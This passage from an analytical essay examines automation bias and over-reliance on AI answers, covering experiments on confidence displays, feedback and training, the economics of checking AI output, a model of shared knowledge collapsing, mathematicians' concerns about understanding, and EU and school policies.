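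However, the researchers had set the display by hand so that it always showed strong support for true texts and none for fabricated ones. Readers could more or less get the answer from the display, and the experiment shows that they noticed it and mostly believed it. Even then, they gave the fabricated text almost 4 out of 10.

The way the topics were assigned also makes the other rows hard to interpret. Among the texts without a signal, every true one was about quantum computing and every fabricated one was about silk or matcha. If quantum computing sounds less believable to non-experts, then non-experts may be better at recognising fabrications than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI banner as lowering the scores of accurate text, but true texts scored higher with the banner than without it, which the topics may also explain.

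A real display would need a way to tell which texts are true. The web search in Zhang and colleagues' program did no better than chance at this on 200 answers, 41 of which were wrong. The full program also has the model answer each question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other. It scored a right answer above a wrong one 53.5% of the time, against 50% by chance, with a margin of error from 43% to 64%. The contradiction test alone did better, at 60%. It reached 92% on questions about recent events, but only three of those answers were wrong, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

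A rough calculation shows what this would do to the benefit. Suppose the display can show only "verified" or "unverified", and readers respond to each as they did in the experiment. A score of 53.5% then means that "verified" appears on right answers just 7 percentage points more often than on wrong ones, say on 70% and 63%. The gap in ratings would shrink from 4.15 points to

0.07 × 4.15 ≈ 0.3

and most of the wrong answers would carry a reassuring "verified". Experts might not be immune either. Lee, Lam and colleagues cite research in which even specialists trusted wrong AI answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them.

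The program also took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is slow for a conversation. The benefit of such a display depends on a reliable signal, which Zhang and colleagues' program doesn't yet provide.

### Pay, feedback and time

An employer can also change the conditions in which people work. Shaw and Nave's participants judged the AI's advice much better when they got both money and immediate feedback. Money alone seems to do less. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quizzes, people with AI were still less accurate than people without it, even when money was offered. Money gives people a reason to check the AI's answers, but it doesn't help much if they can't remember the film.

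Seeing more errors isn't enough to improve people's judgement either. Partway through Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the simulated AI got worse over 72 images, until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered. People performed no better afterwards than before, although the best performers stood to earn a bonus. They apparently didn't find out during the main task which of the AI's answers had been wrong, so they had little to learn from.

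At work, the most common obstacle to checking AI answers may be lack of time. If an employee receives 30 answers a day and each takes five minutes to check, the whole set would take two and a half hours. An employer who allows half an hour allows time for only six, and should say which six. Otherwise the employee may skim all 30 for a minute each, which is long enough to judge the writing but often too short to open a source.

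### What people and employers can do now

There is no strong evidence that any of these measures works in everyday chatbot use, but several are easy enough to try. The table lists those that seem most promising.

| Measure | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own answer before asking | About a minute | Plausible, but the studies above don't test it directly |
| Ask for a source and open it | A few minutes | Some evidence that sources help more than explanations |
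| Tell people exactly what was wrong in an answer | Someone has to find the error | One experiment on a single topic |
| Tell people soon afterwards whether they judged an answer correctly | Someone has to know the right answer | Large effect in one puzzle experiment, where people also earned money |
| Train people through practice | Two hours each, perhaps repeated | One non-randomised school study, which tested pupils two days later |
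| Show confidence labels | Keeping a record of how often each label is right | Good evidence that accurate labels help and inaccurate ones mislead |

The first two methods suit questions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Writing down your own answer before asking the AI for a synonym would waste time. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes takes less effort than anything in the table, but it has the weakest results, and an employer shouldn't count it as protection.

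Feedback is the best place to start, because an employer can use the errors it plants to test checkers to find out whether the other measures work too. Suppose staff accept 70% of the wrong answers before a training course. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 40%, the employer needs about 40 planted errors before the course and another 40 after it. It should also count how many right answers staff reject, because a course that only made them more suspicious of all answers would produce the same fall.

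Emails, reports and plans are harder to test in this way. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* points out that researchers have mostly studied decisions with a correct and an incorrect choice. A draft report may contain 30 claims, some right, some wrong and some misleading, and an employee who accepts the draft accepts them all. An employer can still plant a wrong figure in a draft and see whether anyone corrects it, but that tests only one kind of mistake.

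## Whether keeping people's judgement is a social problem

An employer who trains staff to judge AI answers pays for the training and keeps most of the benefit, so it can decide for itself whether to bother. Schools, professional bodies and governments need a further reason to get involved. The case for involving them has four premises:

1. AI will go on making errors that only people can catch, and some questions will remain that only people have the standing to settle.
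2. Individuals check AI answers less than would be good for everyone, because others bear part of the loss from an error and share the benefit of a check.
3. Better models won't close this gap.
4. Schools, professions and the law can narrow it at an acceptable cost.

The argument holds only if all four are true. For example, if nobody else loses anything when Kira the bookkeeper skips a check, how much she checks is her own business. And if better models will soon close the gap, governments only have to wait.

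### What only people can catch or settle

AI answers still contain many errors. Kubsch cites a 2026 audit in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. But a second program could probably catch many of these, and the share that needs a person to catch it will probably shrink. The errors most likely to remain depend on facts nobody has given the AI. If a patient forgot to mention a fall, only the patient can notice that the answer doesn't take it into account.

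Accuracy doesn't settle who has the standing to make a decision. Suppose an AI correctly tells Nora that a knee operation has an 80% chance of reducing her pain and a 5% chance of making it worse. Whether to have the operation is still up to her, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't change that. Similarly, a judge's ruling binds people because of the judge's office. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want regulators to distinguish between uses where AI assists a decision and uses where its output in effect becomes the decision. Nora needs some judgement of her own if the AI is only to assist her. If she can't weigh the 5% risk against the 80% chance of benefit, she has hardly made the decision herself, even if she signs the consent form.

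One objection is that as AI improves, human checking will add more errors than it removes. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors but also wrongly overturns 2% of its right answers. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 18, so the errors fall from 100 to 68. If it gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer removes five and adds about 20, so the errors rise from 10 to about 25. This reviewer reduces errors only if the AI gets more than about 4% of answers wrong.

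The objection holds for reviewers who overrule an AI from memory or on a hunch. It is weaker for those who look up the evidence, because they will seldom overturn a right answer. People who can recognise wrong answers are also needed to find out whether the AI is wrong on 1% of answers or 10%. Marchal and colleagues suggest that once AI systems know more than people in a field, evaluators should judge how a system reached its conclusion. They want systems to lay out their evidence and state what would prove them wrong. People would still need enough knowledge to follow the explanation.

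So the first premise is safe for questions of standing. For errors it is true today, but less so with each new model.

### Why individuals check too little

Whether a check is worth its cost can depend on whose losses are counted. Suppose an AI is wrong on 0.5% of tax questions, and a $20 call to the tax office catches 80% of its errors. A wrong answer would cost Kira's firm $2,000, so the call would save the firm $8 on average, and she sensibly doesn't make it. But Kira also prints the answer in a newsletter, and nine other firms that follow it would each lose $2,000 if it were wrong. Across all ten firms, a wrong answer would cost $20,000, so the call would save $80 on average, four times what it costs.

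The other firms could each make the call too, but ten calls would cost $200 to prevent the same $80 in losses. Urging everyone to check more would therefore be wasteful. The ten firms need one check that they can all use. Each would gain by paying $2 towards it, but would gain more by letting the other nine pay.

This gap closes if Kira has to compensate her readers, or if they pay her for a newsletter she has checked. It doesn't exist when an answer affects only the person who asked, as with many questions about what to cook or watch.

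People can also leave the checking to each other without meaning to. Kubsch describes science as a network in which researchers evaluate one another's work, so no single check has to be perfect. If three reviewers each independently catch half the errors, only one error in eight gets through, but every error gets through if each reviewer skips the check because they assume the other two are doing it.

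The evidence that people behave this way with AI is indirect. In the film quizzes run by Marcoccia and colleagues, people asked for AI advice less often when a wrong answer cost them money, so their own losses affect how much they rely on it. But the person answering bore all the losses in those quizzes. In a direct test, half the participants would lose ten cents of their own money for a wrong answer, and the other half would lose ten cents of a stranger's. Some people would presumably be just as careful with a stranger's money, which would make the gap smaller than the arithmetic suggests.

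### Whether better models close the gap

The table repeats Kira's calculation for three error rates.

| AI's error rate | Average loss the call prevents for Kira | Average loss it prevents for all ten firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $80 | $800 | She calls, and she should |
| 0.5% | $8 | $80 | She doesn't call, but she should |
| 0.05% | $0.80 | $8 | She doesn't call, and she needn't |

For this question, the gap exists only while the model's error rate is between 0.125% and 1.25%. If the rate is higher, Kira has enough reason to check for her own sake, and if it is lower, checking is a waste of money for everyone. So, contrary to the third premise, better models can close the gap if people keep asking the same questions.

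But they may not. Suppose the model with the 0.05% error rate impresses Kira so much that she uses it for questions with ten times as much at stake. The call would then prevent an average loss of $8 for her and $80 for everyone, the same gap as before. So the premise is plausible if people trust better models with more important work, as they have tended to do so far.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They make the stronger claim that epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, because the main harm is that people skip the evaluation.

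Harm is hard to see in a single case, since someone who gets the right train time from a reliable source loses nothing by not evaluating it. The claim of harm is more convincing for a whole society over many years. If everyone stopped evaluating answers, nobody would notice the answers becoming less accurate, and people might stop producing the knowledge that the answers depend on.

### A model of shared knowledge running down

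The second of these dangers is the subject of a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Nobody in the model is credulous. People know exactly how accurate the AI is and rely on it only as much as benefits them. The model rests on five main assumptions:

- A good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless on its own.
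- The effort of learning produces both. A doctor who puzzles over a patient also adds a little to what all doctors know.
- People ignore that contribution when they decide how much effort to make, because others get the benefit.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI gives advice about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Suppose a doctor's effort raises the chance of understanding a case from 50% to 80%. If an AI's advice already brings that chance to 90%, the same effort might raise it only to 95%. The doctor reasonably makes less effort and still treats today's patient better than before, but that reduced effort leaves future doctors with less general knowledge.

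The model measures the stock of general knowledge by how precisely people can estimate the facts they all need. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 ÷ (next stock) = 1 ÷ (stock + new learning) + change in the world

If the stock is 10 and the change in the world is 0.02, people need to add 2.5 units of new learning to keep the stock at 10, since 1 ÷ (10 + 2.5) + 0.02 = 1 ÷ 10. Without new learning, the stock falls to about 8.3. A smaller stock takes much less new learning to maintain, only about 0.56 units for a stock of 5.

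A smaller stock also gives people less reason to learn, because understanding a case is worth less to someone who lacks the general knowledge to use it. When the stock is already small, halving it reduces the reward for learning by about 29%. What happens next depends on the *elasticity* of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. The table compares new learning with the upkeep the stock needs, each as a share of its level before the stock halved.

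| Elasticity of effort | New learning that remains | Upkeep needed | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | It recovers |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | Borderline |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25% | It keeps falling |

This is why Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge can collapse completely only if the elasticity is above 4. In that case, a sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain, while a less accurate one leads to collapse only if the stock starts too low. Below 4, knowledge doesn't collapse, but a more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge in the long run.

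Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity. An elasticity of 4 means a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third, which seems like a lot for a profession with exams and compulsory training. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention doctors' years of training as something that keeps effort steady, but programmers who answer strangers' questions for free have no training requirement.

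The best-known evidence comes from programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. The drop fits the model, but the discussions may have moved to company wikis and private chats. A solution in a private chat doesn't directly help the next programmer, though it may help indirectly if an AI company trains a model on it.

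The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is already out of date. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and a more recent example is OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version of their model in which AI produces some general knowledge. In that version, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but their main conclusions still hold unless AI's contribution can fully replace people's. How close AI is to doing that probably differs a great deal between mathematics and, say, local tax practice.

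Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model contains only identical generations that do not overlap. It therefore leaves out older people who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results about collapse. They would surely slow the decline, but whether they would stop it depends on whether the young still want to learn from them when an AI gives quicker answers.

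The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Shared knowledge could also suffer in this way, because others would learn less from these researchers even if the researchers themselves learned as much as before.

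MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes the drastic remedy that follows from the model, which is a temporary moratorium on AI agents until knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think a cap is politically infeasible, because no company wants to make its product worse and countries would have to enforce the limit together. A cap would also mean deliberately giving patients worse advice, based on a number that nobody has measured.

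The model also supports a much more attractive remedy, which is to pool what people learn, for example through public forums and open repositories. In the model, this always makes people better off. Who does the pooling may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a different model, that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

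### When nobody understands the answer

Mathematicians have a different reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it required new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI can produce the solution without any of this happening.

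They add that other professions face the same threat, since years of training have also taught people to ask new questions. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) likewise calls human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Harris co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians about AI.

More than 7,200 people signed the medallists' declaration within five days, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers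 they publish. Doğan says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities reward.

AI can also help people understand. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports using it to understand mathematical ideas better. But this is one person's experience, and Baker is an established mathematician who learned the subject without AI. A student who starts with AI may not get the same benefit.

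People may also misjudge how much they understand. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists might think they understand a phenomenon because an AI predicts it well, or think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that can be tested with AI. Messeri and Crockett also worried that scientists would treat AI as free of any point of view. They argued that these things could happen but did not measure whether they do.

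How much the rest of society should care whether people understand a theorem depends on what the theorem is for. Nguyen is right about uses such as engineering, where a theorem only has to be correct. But somebody has to decide which questions to ask next and teach the next generation, and both are hard without understanding. A better model that proves more theorems won't help people understand one that nobody can explain.

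### Writing, calculators and experts

People have had similar fears before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not. Kallel and El Louadi list later alarms about printing, the telephone and the internet, and think this history should make us more sceptical of the latest one. Writing extended memory, and calculators raised the standard of mathematics expected of people. Nguyen adds that finding one's longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody misses the skill now that satellites do it.

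Kallel and El Louadi reply to their own objection that AI is the first tool to replace the step of reasoning itself, where earlier ones stored or transmitted its results. This can't be quite right, since a calculator also replaces a kind of reasoning. But a calculator replaces only one narrow kind, and does so far more reliably than a chatbot. (Socrates also complained that a written text can't answer questions. Chatbots can, which makes them a better teacher than a scroll and also a more persuasive source of errors.)

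A better reply is that the earlier fears did not come true partly because people acted on them. Societies built schools to teach reading, and teachers went on teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. Kallel and El Louadi themselves credit the good outcomes to how institutions and individuals adapted. History therefore gives good reason to expect that people can cope with AI, but it does not justify doing nothing.

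Others object that people have always depended on experts. Marchal and colleagues agree that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, doctors and journalists. They add that AI could make this dependence safer. A patient could use AI to translate a doctor's jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask.

But dependence on experts works partly because other experts can catch their mistakes. If a doctor misreads a scan, a colleague with different training may read it correctly. Two copies of the same AI model are much more likely to misread it in the same way. Marchal and colleagues worry that fields could eventually become so complicated that people depend entirely on AI to understand them, with no human expert left to give a second opinion.

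This objection does narrow the argument. Most people don't need to be able to check a cancer diagnosis, as long as enough people can and the rest can reach them. But individual hospitals may not pay to train enough doctors to do this, because a doctor who keeps the skill can leave for another hospital. Trained doctors are then like Kira's phone call, in that everybody needs them and nobody wants to pay for them.

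### Whose judgement others may protect

Protecting people's judgement can be paternalistic. An adult who prefers to let an AI plan every meal and write every letter may lose some skills, but they have the right to make that choice. A government that made the AI worse to keep them in practice would be overriding their choice for their own good.

The objection doesn't apply when an AI's mistake would harm someone other than its user. Requiring a pharmacist to check an AI's suggested dose, for example, protects the patient. The objection is also weak for schools, where teachers already make children practise things they would rather skip, and for students who enrol in a course because they want to learn. It is strongest against general limits on what adults may use for their own affairs, and the cap on accuracy is the clearest example.

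Anthropic takes a position between these in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, since someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. It also accepts the kind of trust people place in a good doctor, if that trust depends on how reliable the AI is.

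This test is sensible because it leaves the choice to the user, but it is harder to apply than it looks. A student asking for an essay at midnight may want something different from what the same student would want a month before the exam, and Claude usually sees only the midnight request. The constitution also states the aims of a company that earns money when people use its product, so it is not evidence of what happens to people's thinking in practice.

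### What schools, professions and governments do

European Union law addresses both AI literacy and automation bias. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, passed in 2024, has required companies that supply or use AI systems to do what they can to make sure their staff know enough about AI. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers have to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can override or stop the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. It also proposed replacing companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training.

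Both articles rely on measures with weak support. Experiments have found that telling people to be cautious changes little, and short lessons can make them more suspicious of correct answers as well as wrong ones. The power to override helps only if the overseer is right often enough, as the example of the reviewer with the 2% error rate shows. Regulators could instead require companies to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch and how many correct answers those overseers reject.

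Governments have taken different approaches to AI in schools. Estonia began giving upper-secondary students access to AI chatbots in September 2025, along with training for their teachers. China's education ministry issued guidelines in May 2025 that bar primary-school pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own. Estonia hopes pupils will learn judgement by using AI under guidance, while China wants young children to learn without it first. There is no good evidence yet that either policy has improved pupils' judgement, and national policies are hard to evaluate because they leave few similar schools unaffected for comparison.

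Kubsch would combine the two approaches by first teaching pupils some of the subject, then having teachers gradually withdraw their support as the pupils take over the checking. Kubsch argues that pupils need this habit themselves, because a safe chatbot at school doesn't protect a pupil who uses a different one at home. Because pupils differ in how much they know and how inclined they are to question an answer, Kubsch expects that giving them all the same AI in the same way will widen the gap between the well prepared and the rest. If so, a policy could raise average marks while leaving the pupils who most need judgement with less of it, and an evaluation that reported only the average would not show this.

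It is cheaper for a profession to do some of the checking for its members. Suppose a bookkeepers' association picks the 500 questions that its members most often ask an AI, checks each answer for $20 and publishes the results, at a total cost of $10,000. If ten firms use each answer and the figures are otherwise the same as Kira's, the list prevents an average loss of $40,000. Nobody has to become more vigilant, and the published answers add to shared knowledge. But the association has to keep the answers up to date, and the list won't help a member with an unusual question.

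For those questions, professions can make members bear more of the losses they cause, as courts do when they charge lawyers for the time opponents spend exposing invented cases. But members may then become too cautious. If the association fined Kira $50,000 for an error that costs everyone $20,000 in total, she would call the tax office even if the AI was wrong only once in 2,000 answers, and the call would cost more than twice what it saved on average.
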